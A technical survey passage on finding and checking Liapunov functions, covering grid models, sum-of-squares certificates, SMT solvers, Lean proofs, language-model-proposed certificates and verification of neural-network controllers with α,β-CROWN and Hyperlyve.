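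Pola and colleagues try the method on a pendulum with strong friction, θ″ = −1.96 sin θ − 6θ′ + u, where the torque u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. They want the pendulum to perform one periodic motion twice, a second one once, and the first twice again. On a finite model, this means finding a path through a graph. With τ = 2 and a spacing of 0.4, the model has 25 states, and a simple search finds the twelve commands that produce this sequence.

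The precision they state for this grid, 0.25, is wrong. They calculate that the distance between two traces shrinks like e^(−2.08t), which would leave 0.024 of an initial 0.25 after two seconds. But friction this strong makes the pendulum return slowly. Near the bottom, small differences obey d″ = −1.96d − 6d′, whose slower solution shrinks only like e^(−0.35t), and away from the bottom the restoring force is weaker still. Two traces 0.25 apart can therefore still be 0.125 apart after two seconds, and adding 0.2 for the rounding gives more than 0.25. For a precision of 0.25, the spacing would have to be 0.25 or less, which means at least 81 grid points. The mistake seems to come from using a lower bound on V where the calculation needs an upper one.

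The theorem itself is unaffected. The pendulum stayed within 0.25 of the plan at all twelve sampling times in the simulation, so that run did not reveal the gap in the proof.

Because the matching works in both directions, a search that finds no controller is also informative: up to the error ε, none exists for the real system with commands of that kind. An earlier one-sided version of the method did not allow this conclusion. Two later extensions widen the class of systems:

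- The system may switch between several modes. According to *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012), a grid model still works if all the modes share one Liapunov function for the distance between traces.
- The environment may disturb the system. The definition above then has a loophole, because it allows a system to match a step by picking a convenient disturbance, and no controller can pick the weather. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) uses an alternating version of the definition, which keeps the controller's choices apart from the environment's. It proves that suitable models exist but leaves their construction for non-linear systems to future work.

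The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. A system of six variables that each behave like x⁺ = 0.5x + u needs 21⁶ grid points, about 86 million, for a precision of 0.1. A precision of 0.05 raises this to 4.75 billion. A decision diagram may store the model compactly, but a program that builds the grid directly still has to compute a successor for every combination of grid point and command.

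### Traces that drift apart

If traces move apart, no grid gives an approximate bisimulation of this kind, as Pola and colleagues show for x′ = x. The real numbers are uncountable, so in any model with countably many symbols, some symbol must be related to two different starting states. The gap between the two traces grows exponentially and eventually exceeds 2ε, after which no symbol can be within ε of both.

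*Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) gives a weaker guarantee, but it requires only a bound on how far two traces can drift apart in a given time. The model can account for this drift by including every successor that the bound permits.

A grid with spacing 0.1 and commands that are multiples of 0.1 give a finite model of the unstable system x⁺ = 2x + u. A state within 0.05 of the grid point q moves to within 0.1 of 2q + u, so the model gives q three successors, 2q + u and its two neighbours. Choosing u = −2q in the model always leads to −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and the same controller keeps the real state within 0.1 of zero after the first step.

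A failed search is now much weaker evidence that no controller exists. Suppose the goal is to stay within 0.05 of zero. In the model, every command may lead to a grid point other than 0, so the search finds no controller. But a controller that measures x exactly can choose u = −2x and reach zero in one step. A finer grid helps, but the designer cannot tell from the failure whether the grid is too coarse or no controller exists.

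### Cells with clocks

Wisniewski and Sloth divide the space along the level sets of Liapunov functions rather than into a square grid, which does not account for the direction in which the system moves. A trace can cross these boundaries only towards lower values, so the model contains no steps back. Each cell also has clocks that record the shortest and longest time a trace can spend there. The result is a timed automaton, which existing tools can check against deadlines, such as whether every trace reaches the goal within five seconds.

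For x′ = −x, starting at |x| = 1 with the goal |x| < 0.1, we can divide the range of |x| into cells at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Between 1 and 0.5, |x| falls at a rate between 0.5 and 1, so the trace spends 0.5 to 1 second there. The same bounds hold for the next two cells, because the width and the rates both halve from one cell to the next. The last cell, from 0.125 to 0.1, takes 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. In total, the system takes 1.7 to 3.25 seconds to reach the edge of its goal.

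The exact time is about 2.30 seconds. Using |x| as a single Liapunov function with one fixed rate of decrease gave a limit of 10. The cells give a tighter limit because each has its own rate, and narrower cells would bring the two bounds closer together. Neither method requires solving the differential equation. With several variables, one function cuts the space into nested shells and further functions divide the shells into smaller cells, so the method needs a family of Liapunov functions before it can start.

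## Finding and checking Liapunov functions as formulas

The grids, the timed cells and the 1994 rules all need a known Liapunov function. Finding one is a separate job from checking it. The search can use guesswork, because a wrong guess only wastes time, but the check has to be right at every state.

Take the system

x' = −x³ + xy²,  y' = −y³

Its linear approximation at the origin is x' = 0, y' = 0, so the matrix equation for linear systems is no help. A reasonable guess is V = ½(x² + ky²) for some positive number k. The chain rule gives

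V' = −(x⁴ − x²y² + ky⁴)

so V works if the polynomial in brackets is positive everywhere except at the origin.

Testing it at sample states is quick but can't prove that it holds at every state. With k = 0.249999, the bracket is negative wherever x²/y² lies between 0.499 and 0.501. These states form four wedges, each about 0.054 degrees wide, and V rises inside them. Two thousand samples in random directions would miss all four wedges about 30% of the time. More samples would make a miss less likely, but a slightly different k gives narrower wedges. A bound on how fast V' can change would let the samples cover the states between them, but such a bound is itself a claim about every state.

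### Sums of squares

A polynomial cannot be negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For k = 1,

x⁴ − x²y² + y⁴ = (x² − ½y²)² + ¾y⁴

Both terms are zero only at the origin, and V grows without limit, so the origin is asymptotically stable from every starting state. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the right-hand side.

A computer can find such identities. Put the products that the squares may contain into a list, z = (x², xy, y²), and write the polynomial as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix. The term x²y² can come from x² times y² or from xy times xy, which leaves one number c free:

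Q = [[1, 0, c], [0, −1 − 2c, 0], [c, 0, k]]

If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every list of numbers z, a standard factorisation of Q turns the polynomial into a sum of squares. This Q is positive semidefinite only if c ≤ −½ and c² ≤ k, so k must be at least ¼. Choosing c = −½ and k = 1 gives the identity above.

The entries of Q depend linearly on k and c, so the search is a semidefinite program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and make a matrix positive semidefinite. Efficient solvers exist for such problems. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) defines a sum-of-squares Liapunov function as a polynomial V for which both V and −V' are sums of squares. Once the user fixes the degree of V, they can search for all its coefficients with a single semidefinite program.

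An engineer needs to know that a polynomial is never negative, but testing this is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree 4, so the search requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares instead. This condition is stricter. For example, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y²z² + z⁶ is not a sum of squares, but it is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and z⁶ is at least their geometric mean, x²y²z². Ahmadi and Parrilo found a system for which the search fails at a given degree although a polynomial Liapunov function of that degree exists. For homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, they proved that if a polynomial Liapunov function exists, a sum-of-squares one also exists, possibly of higher degree.

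Q grows with the degree of V and the number of variables. Amir Ali Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), gives a formula for the size of Q for homogeneous cubic systems, the kind in the example. Q has 3 rows for two variables and a V of degree 2, 220 rows for ten variables and degree 4, and 8,855 rows for twenty variables and degree 6.

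The thesis also proves that deciding stability is NP-hard for these cubic systems. If F is a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4, the system x' = −∇F(x) is asymptotically stable exactly when F is positive away from the origin. Ahmadi shows how to build an F that is positive away from the origin exactly when a given logic puzzle has no solution. Any fast test for stability would therefore also be a fast test for whether such a puzzle has a solution.

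### Rounding errors

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded decimals. The smallest k that works in the example is exactly ¼, where c² = k and Q has no slack. A solver asked for this minimum might well return k = 0.249999, which is within a typical tolerance, and report success. But with that k, the function rises in the four wedges.

Exact arithmetic repairs such an answer if there is some slack:

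1. Ask the solver for a solution well inside the permitted range. Suppose it returns k = 0.9999998 and c = −0.6000001.
2. Round these to simple fractions, k = 1 and c = −3/5, and compute the remaining entry of Q exactly from −1 − 2c, which gives 1/5.
3. Factorise Q in exact fractions. The result is x⁴ − x²y² + y⁴ = (x² − (3/5)y²)² + (1/5)x²y² + (16/25)y⁴.

The coefficients of the squares are positive, so the identity is a proof, and the solver's rounding no longer matters. Ahmadi supports his claims about positive definite matrices with exact factorisations of this kind, including one for a matrix with 27 rows. Devadze, Magron and Streif go further in *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) by checking exact sum-of-squares proofs in Minlog, a program that verifies formal proofs.

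In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven Liapunov functions that a tool based on floating-point sums of squares had accepted, and could confirm only three under the original, unrelaxed conditions.

### Stable systems without a polynomial Liapunov function

No amount of exact arithmetic helps if the system has no polynomial Liapunov function to find. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a very simple system of this kind in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

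x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y

It is stable, as V = ln(1 + x²) + y² shows. The chain rule gives

V' = 2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²)

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without limit, so every trace converges to the origin.

A polynomial can't be a Liapunov function for this system because some traces travel very far before they come back. While y is above 1, x moves away from zero. A trace that starts at (k, k), with k above 1, reaches the line y = 1 after ln k seconds, when x has grown to e^(k−1). For k = 20, the trace goes from (20, 20) to about (178,000,000, 1) in three seconds. A Liapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the first, but for large k a polynomial is higher there, because its value grows exponentially with k at the second point and only like a power of k at the first. (If the polynomial is constant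 along y = 1, the argument works with another horizontal line.) The logarithm in V compresses large values of x, so for k = 20, V falls from about 406 to 39.

This failure occurs only far from the origin. The derivative of x² + y² is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative for all y < 1 except at the origin, so this polynomial still proves local stability. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), Ahmadi and Bachir El Khadir gave a system that has no polynomial Liapunov function even close to the origin, nor any other Liapunov function with a convergent power series there.

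Neither of these systems is homogeneous. Ahmadi conjectured in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) that an asymptotically stable homogeneous system always has a polynomial Liapunov function. In *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018), Ahmadi and El Khadir proved the slightly weaker result that such a system always has a Liapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials. They also proved that semidefinite programming can find it.

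The conjecture itself is false. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, refuted it with

x' = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,  y' = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, the system is

r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ),  θ' = r²

Each trace circles the origin anticlockwise. Its distance from the origin grows 34-fold during part of every half turn, but shrinks to about 1/23 of its starting value over the whole half turn. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) cancels out these swings. Its derivative along each trace is −2r² times the function itself, so the system is asymptotically stable.

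To see why no homogeneous polynomial works, suppose that P is one, of degree 2N. It can be written as r^(2N)p(θ). Let g = p'/(2Np), where p' is the derivative with respect to θ. P never rises along a trace only if

w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g

is never negative. Over a full turn p returns to its starting value, so g averages zero and w averages 1. A function that is never negative and averages 1 can contain a wave of the form cos 2θ with an amplitude of at most 2. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove, by factorising p, that the corresponding wave in g has an amplitude below 2, whatever the degree of P. Together w and g would have to make up a wave of amplitude 5, which is impossible.

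Other polynomials fail too, even near the origin, because their lowest-degree terms would form a homogeneous polynomial that met the same condition. A ratio does work, as Ahmadi and El Khadir's theorem requires:

V = (x² + y²)((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵

No counterexample has fewer variables or a lower degree, because stable linear systems have quadratic Liapunov functions, stable homogeneous systems with one variable have the Liapunov function x², and homogeneous systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable. Liu and Fitzsimmons discovered the counterexample with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro, which also produced first versions of the arguments.

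### Exact and approximate solvers

For polynomials, an exact check always exists. In the first example, V works if x⁴ − x²y² + ky⁴ > 0 for all x and y that are not both zero. Alfred Tarski found a procedure for quantifier elimination, which rewrites any such statement about polynomials over the real numbers as an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". Here the result is k > ¼. Quantifier elimination can also decide whether a system has any polynomial Liapunov function of a given degree, by treating all the coefficients as unknowns.

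Quantifier elimination does not decide stability, because nobody knows how high a degree of polynomial Liapunov function to try. In the 1970s Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm can decide the stability of polynomial systems, and he conjectured that none can. The question is still open. A theorem guaranteeing a polynomial Liapunov function of some computable degree would have provided such an algorithm, but the counterexamples rule out that theorem, even for homogeneous systems. Quantifier elimination also becomes impractically slow as the number of variables grows, and it does not cover sines or exponentials.

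Solvers such as dReal handle those functions by allowing a small tolerance δ. To check V, dReal looks for a counterexample, such as a state other than the origin where V' ≥ 0. It can give two answers:

- "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the condition holds exactly.
- "δ-sat" means that a counterexample exists to a version of the condition loosened by δ. The original condition may be true or false.

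A correct Liapunov function can easily produce the inconclusive answer near an equilibrium. For x' = −x and V = x², the derivative is −2x². With δ = 0.001, the loosened question is whether any state satisfies −2x² ≥ −0.001, and every state within 0.022 of the origin does. A smaller δ shrinks this interval but never removes it, because V' tends to zero at the origin.

The usual remedy is to leave out a small ball around the origin. If V' is negative in the rest of a bounded sublevel set, every trace that starts in the set reaches the ball. The trace may leave the ball again, but it stays inside the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball. If this smaller set fits inside the goal, that is enough for a specification with a fixed tolerance, such as a for-all automaton whose goal is |x| < ε, but it does not prove convergence. When the linear approximation is asymptotically stable, its quadratic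 Liapunov function can be used inside the ball, provided that it is also a Liapunov function for the original system throughout the ball.

Sometimes the gap is unnecessary. Cao and colleagues list a system from earlier work,

x₁' = −x₁³ − x₂²,  x₂' = x₁x₂ − x₂³

which an earlier study had checked with dReal only outside a ball of radius 0.1. The linear approximation is zero here, so it cannot fill the gap. But the derivative of x₁² + x₂² is −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴, which proves convergence from every starting state in one line.

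Allowing a tolerance also makes some harder questions decidable. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) writes the definition of stability itself as a formula and reduces checking stability to deciding that formula with tolerance δ. It also gives an upper limit on the complexity of this decision for a bounded version of stability. According to *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020), these solvers can also search for a Liapunov function if the user supplies its general form with unknown coefficients.

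### Proposing and refuting

A solver that returns counterexamples can guide the search. A learner proposes a function that satisfies the Liapunov conditions at a finite list of states. The solver looks for a state where the function violates them, the learner adds this state to its list, and the process repeats until the solver proves that none exists.

In the first example, the learner only has to choose k. A state (x, y) rules out every k for which x⁴ − x²y² + ky⁴ ≤ 0. Suppose the learner always proposes a value just above the latest limit:

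| Proposed k | Counterexample | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2, 3) | k > 0.2469 |
| 0.248 | (5, 7) | k > 0.2499 |
| 0.24995 | (12, 17) | k > 0.249997 |

This can continue forever, with k approaching ¼ but never reaching it. If the learner doubles the limit after the first counterexample, it proposes k = 0.49, and the solver finds no further counterexample. Proposals that leave a margin therefore help practical tools, just as they help exact rounding.

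The learner can use any method. Some tools adjust the coefficients of a polynomial and others train a neural network to serve as V. The two approaches need different kinds of solver.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant checks a proof step by step against fixed rules of logic. KeYmaera X is one designed for hybrid systems. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which [x' = f(x)] P means that P holds at every state that the differential equation can reach from the present one. Stability of the origin then becomes

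∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x (|x| < δ → [x' = f(x)] |x| < ε)

*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) derives Liapunov's theorem inside this logic, following the classical proof with its sphere and smaller ball. To prove that a particular system is stable, a user then only has to prove the inequalities for V and V'.

KeYmaera X passes some of the arithmetic to outside programs. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, point out that its users must therefore trust tools such as Mathematica and SMT solvers. Their library uses Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every proof, whether a person or a program wrote it.

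Doll and Shames also proved a more general form of Liapunov's theorem. Let K be the goal, which may be a single state or a set. K is stable if

- V is continuous, is zero on K and is positive everywhere else,
- V never rises along a trace, and
- some sublevel set {V ≤ δ₀}, with δ₀ > 0, is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded).

The proof shows that the small sublevel sets shrink towards K and that no trace leaves them. It doesn't use a sphere, so it also works for traces that jump, and one theorem covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems. However, the conditions on V must hold on the whole state space, because otherwise they could fail to cover a distant state where V is small.

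Other parts of control theory have similar proofs. Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's principle in 2017 in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) uses Lean to extend this kind of work to system identification, the fitting of models to measured data.

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are right, as Doll and Shames warn. Suppose someone defined stability with δ ≥ 0 instead of δ > 0. Every equilibrium would then count as stable, because one could always choose δ = 0, and no state is at a distance of less than 0 from the equilibrium. Lean's kernel would accept the proof. A person still has to check that the definitions express what the engineer means.

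### Language models that propose certificates

Because the checker verifies each proposed Liapunov function, nobody needs to understand how the program that proposes it works. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to take a system of equations and output a Liapunov function.

Training the model needed millions of solved examples, which no general method could supply. Alfarano and colleagues therefore chose a random V first and then built a system along whose traces V never rises. They multiplied each component of −∇V by a random non-negative function, added motion along the level sets of V, and simplified the result to hide how they had made it. Using x' = −∇V alone would have made the task too easy, because the model could have recovered V by integrating the equations.

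The models found correct functions for 99% of new systems made in the same way, and for 73% on test sets of a different kind. Adding 300 easier examples to the training set raised the 73% to 84%. The models succeeded on 10.1% of random polynomial systems, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods, and on 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems. They also found a non-polynomial Liapunov function for the 2011 system.

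Checking a candidate function took longer than proposing one. On functions already known to be correct, an SMT solver failed to finish within ten minutes in 17.4% of cases and within an hour in 5.9%. Alfarano and colleagues counted unfinished checks as failures, so their success rates may be too low. However, for non-polynomial systems the solver guarantees the conditions only inside a chosen ball around the origin, which is weaker than the "global" in the paper's title implies.

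LLM2Cert, from October 2026, uses a general language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and stricter checks. For each system it goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a Liapunov or barrier function and, if needed, a controller.
2. A program writes down every condition that the proposal must satisfy, and tests the conditions at a few thousand sample states. A violation sends the proposal back, but passing proves nothing.
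3. Each remaining condition goes to SMT solvers, with 30 seconds for each solver, or to Lean.
4. If the solvers time out or answer "δ-sat", the model tries to write a Lean proof of the same condition. It has up to six rounds and 15 minutes, and sees Lean's error messages after each failure.
5. If a condition fails or remains open, the model receives the evidence and proposes something new, up to five times.

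One example has the equations

x₁' = x₂ + u₁,  x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

where the controller chooses u₁ and u₂ between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²) and a barrier equivalent to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The solvers quickly verified the limits on the controls and the signs of B on the two sets. The last condition, that B falls everywhere on the unit circle, contains a cosine, and the only solver that could take it as written timed out. The model's third Lean proof succeeded. It shows that B' ≤ −0.3 on the circle.

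Lean may not have been necessary here. Cao and colleagues ruled out dReal because it needs limits on the variables, and the problem allows any real x₁ and x₂. But the condition concerns only the unit circle, where both variables lie between −1 and 1, so adding those limits would not change the claim. The margin of 0.3 is also large compared with dReal's tolerance of 0.001.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems. They took 80 from earlier work, after removing duplicates and systems that were simpler than they looked, and added 25 that were modified or new. Twenty-five of the 105 have five or more variables.

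| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 63 |
| Feedback, SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Feedback, Lean only | 60 |
| Full method | 81 |

The first row comes from runs of the full method that succeeded without feedback, not from a separate experiment, but it still suggests that having both checkers matters at least as much as having feedback. Of the 81 successful certificates, the solvers alone could verify all 41 for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone verified 34 of those 40 but took over ten minutes each on average. The quality of the error messages also made a large difference. Cao and colleagues reran 26 failed Lean proofs with different levels of feedback. The model repaired one when told only that each proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given sorted messages and suggested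 lemmas.

LLM2Cert solved 40 of 51 problems that at least one of five earlier tools could attempt. The earlier tools together solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results passed a check of the exact conditions. LLM2Cert failed on two of the problems that the earlier tools solved.

Of the 24 failed runs, ten ended when a call to write a Lean proof timed out or the overall deadline passed, six never produced a proposal that the program could read, and one reached the limit on requests to the language model. These failures don't show whether a certificate exists.

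If the checker is sound, an untrusted proposer can waste time but cannot get a bad proof accepted. This works only if the proposer cannot change the theorem, so LLM2Cert fixes it and all its definitions before the model starts on a proof. It also rejects proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or use any axiom beyond the standard ones.

The results still depend on trusting the solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the successful runs. The Lean kernel checked only the other 43. An error in a solver, or in the program that translates conditions for it, could cause a false claim to be accepted, and a proposer that tries many candidates has more chances to trigger such an error.

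## Controllers that are neural networks

A neural-network controller computes its commands from the measured state through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z) or the S-shaped function tanh. Once training has set the weights, the controller is a fixed function u = π(x), so Liapunov's theorem applies to the closed loop unchanged. The hard part is finding a Liapunov function V and checking its conditions.

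Older verification methods mostly fail on neural-network controllers. Nobody designed the weights with an energy argument in mind, so there is no obvious candidate for V. Sum-of-squares programs need polynomials, and neither ReLU nor tanh is one. Treating each ReLU neuron as a switch turns the controller into a hybrid system with linear modes, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. SMT solvers such as dReal accept ReLU and tanh, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that these solvers scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

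### Training a second network as the Liapunov function

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, let a second network serve as V and trained it together with the controller. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly V violates Liapunov's conditions at sample states x₁, …, xₙ. In its basic form the loss is

V(0)² + average of max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + average of max(0, V′(xᵢ))

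The three terms penalise a V that is not zero at the goal, is negative somewhere, or rises along a trace.

This loss has an obvious flaw, since the useless function V = 0 makes it zero. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, replace max(0, z) by the smooth function ln(1 + e⁸ᶻ)/8. It is still about 0.087 at z = 0, so training keeps pushing V up and V′ down after the conditions hold. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, add explicit margins instead. For systems that move in steps, their loss at a state x is

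β max(0, ρ min(|x|, κ) − V(x)) + max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ)

where x⁺ is the next state. The first term requires V to grow with the distance from the goal, up to a cap, and the second requires V to fall by at least δ.

The network's architecture can also guarantee that V is positive away from the origin. In one of the designs that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test, V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², and the layers of the network G keep the distance between any two outputs between μ and ν times the distance between their inputs. V then lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|² whatever the weights are, so it remains only to prove that V decreases along trajectories.

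Training the controller and V together from random weights often fails, because a random controller may make the closed loop unstable, in which case no V exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together.

As with other proposed certificates, a checker then has to prove the conditions everywhere or return a counterexample for further training.

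### Bounding a small network by hand

The leading checkers for networks work by bounding a function over a whole box of states at once. Suppose a plant follows x⁺ = 1.5x + u, so that without control it runs away from 0. For x ≥ 0 the controller is the small network

u = −ReLU(x) + 0.75 ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2)

and for negative x it gives the mirror-image command. Let V = |x|, which is itself a ReLU network because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Write r₁ for ReLU(x − 1) and r₂ for ReLU(x − 2). For x ≥ 0 the next state is 0.5x + 0.75r₁ − 0.5r₂, which is never negative, so in one step V falls by

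F(x) = 0.5x − 0.75r₁ + 0.5r₂

The aim is to prove that F > 0 for 0 < x ≤ 4.

The crudest method gives each term its worst value separately. On the box from 0 to 4, r₁ is at most 3 and the other two terms are at least 0, so F ≥ −2.25. This bound is far too low, because r₁ is 3 only when x is 4, where the other terms are also large.

A better method encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ < 0 < u, then

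αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign in the box, the neuron is simply 0 or z and no error arises. The upper line is needed where a neuron lowers F and the lower line where it raises F. On the whole box, r₁ ≤ 0.75x, and r₂ ≥ 0 if α = 0. This gives F ≥ −0.0625x, which is −0.25 at x = 4.

A negative lower bound does not mean that F is negative anywhere. It may only mean that the lines are too loose, so the next step is to split the box and bound each half again:

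| Box | r₁ | r₂ | Bound on F | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | at most 0.75x | at least 0 | −0.0625x | −0.25 |
| 2 to 4 | exactly x − 1 | exactly x − 2 | 0.25x − 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 2 | at most 0.5x | exactly 0 | 0.125x | 0, at x = 0 |

One split is enough to show that F is positive everywhere except at the goal. The crude method would still fail on the box from 2 to 4, where it gives −1.25, because it does not account for all three terms depending on the same x.

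Choosing α well can avoid a split. On the box from 1 to 4, r₁ is exact and only r₂ is uncertain. With α = 0 the bound on F drops to −0.25 at x = 4, and with α = 1 it drops to 0 at x = 1. With α = ½ the bound is 0.25 throughout the box, which is the true minimum of F.

### What α,β-CROWN adds

The program α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to networks with many layers. It works back from the output to the input, replacing each neuron by one of its two lines, until it has a linear function of the state that lies below F throughout the box. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation with that needed for a gradient in training. They list similar lines for tanh, sine, multiplication and other operations, so the program can handle the plant, the controller and V as one function.

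The α in the name refers to choosing the slopes by optimisation, and the β to a method of splitting on whether a neuron is on or off, as an alternative to splitting the box. A typical check goes as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the gradient of F downhill from many starting states.
2. If there is none, bound F once over the whole box.
3. If the bound is inconclusive, split the box and bound the parts, along with a search for counterexamples in each. Repeat until every part is proved, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

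A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program can choose which side of a box to cut by multiplying each side's length by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and picking the side with the largest product.

Boxes are convenient for the program but not for Liapunov's theorem, which needs a set that no trace leaves. Li and colleagues solve this for systems that move in steps by checking, for every x in a box B, that one of two things is true:

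- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

Under the first option, the conditions need to hold only in the sublevel set V < ρ. At each step from a state in that set, V shrinks by a fixed proportion and the next state stays in the box B, so the part of the set in B belongs to the region of attraction. In continuous time, a trace could leave through a face of the box, so the velocity must not point outwards at any state on a face of the box at which V < ρ.

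A proportional decrease also gives some protection against disturbances. In the example, V shrinks by at least an eighth at every step from any |x| ≤ 4. If a gust then moves the state by up to 0.5 at each step, |x| is at most 0.875 × 4 + 0.5 = 4, so the state never leaves this range. In the general rule given by Li and colleagues, if a disturbance raises V by at most v per step, the set V ≤ ρ remains safe when v/κ ≤ ρ.

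### Trouble at the equilibrium

The last row of the worked table shows the same difficulty that dReal has near an equilibrium. F is zero at the equilibrium, so no box containing it can have a strictly positive lower bound. In the example, the bound of 0 is exact, and a test for F ≥ 0.125x would pass in exact arithmetic. With a curved plant or rounded numbers, the bound usually falls slightly below zero near the equilibrium. The margin δ in the training loss causes the same problem, because V cannot fall by a fixed amount from states where it is almost zero.

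One solution is to allow a small tolerance, but the condition must also require a proportional decrease in V. Li and colleagues first present the condition V(x⁺) − V(x) < ε for a small positive ε. This alone proves very little, since V could rise by almost ε at every step. Their code checks the stronger condition V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. If a trace stays in the box, V then eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less, because the 10% decrease is larger than the 10⁻⁶ tolerance whenever V is above 10⁻⁵.

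For continuous time, they exclude a small sublevel set V < c₁ and prove that V decreases between c₁ and a larger value c₂. They say this "essentially" proves a region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a neighbourhood but are more careful, writing that this can give practical stability, where the state ends up close to the goal, but not asymptotic stability.

The size of the hole around the equilibrium varies widely between methods. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶. They put the excluded radius at about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, 10⁻² for LyZNet and 0.1, after rescaling, for a two-stage method based on α,β-CROWN. For most robots, a hole of 10⁻⁶ is too small for a sensor to detect. If the controller is smooth inside the hole, full convergence can be proved using the linear approximation there, as with dReal. A ReLU controller may have a corner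 exactly at the equilibrium, in which case it has no single linear approximation there.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, makes V a ReLU network. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat walls and is linear within each region. Crossing a wall turns at least one neuron on or off. Before checking anything, the program finds all the regions by starting in one, crossing each of its walls into the neighbouring regions, and repeating this from each new region. It uses the network's layers to divide the work among processors, because each region of one layer contains its own separate set of regions of the next.

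Both conditions are simpler within a region, where V is linear. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, so V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at every corner other than the origin. The gradient of V is a constant vector w, so V′ = w·f(x), and only the plant and its controller still need bounding.

A network usually has far fewer regions than on–off patterns. In a 300-neuron network used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in eight seconds. But Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the origin is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

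One of their theorems needs a correction. They argue that V′ < 0 inside every region is enough, even if V′ = 0 on some walls, because a smooth trace cannot follow a closed path with corners. This argument holds with two variables, where walls are line segments, but with three variables a wall is a flat surface and can contain a circle. A smooth system can then have V falling everywhere except on one circle inside a wall, and a state on that circle goes round it forever. Requiring V′ < 0 on the walls as well repairs the proof. A program already does this if it bounds V′ below zero over closed boxes.

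### What the newest methods have proved

| System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, network controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 2 | V falls throughout a box | 11 s |
| Two-jointed arm, network controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | V falls for angles and speeds within ±π/8 | 53 min |
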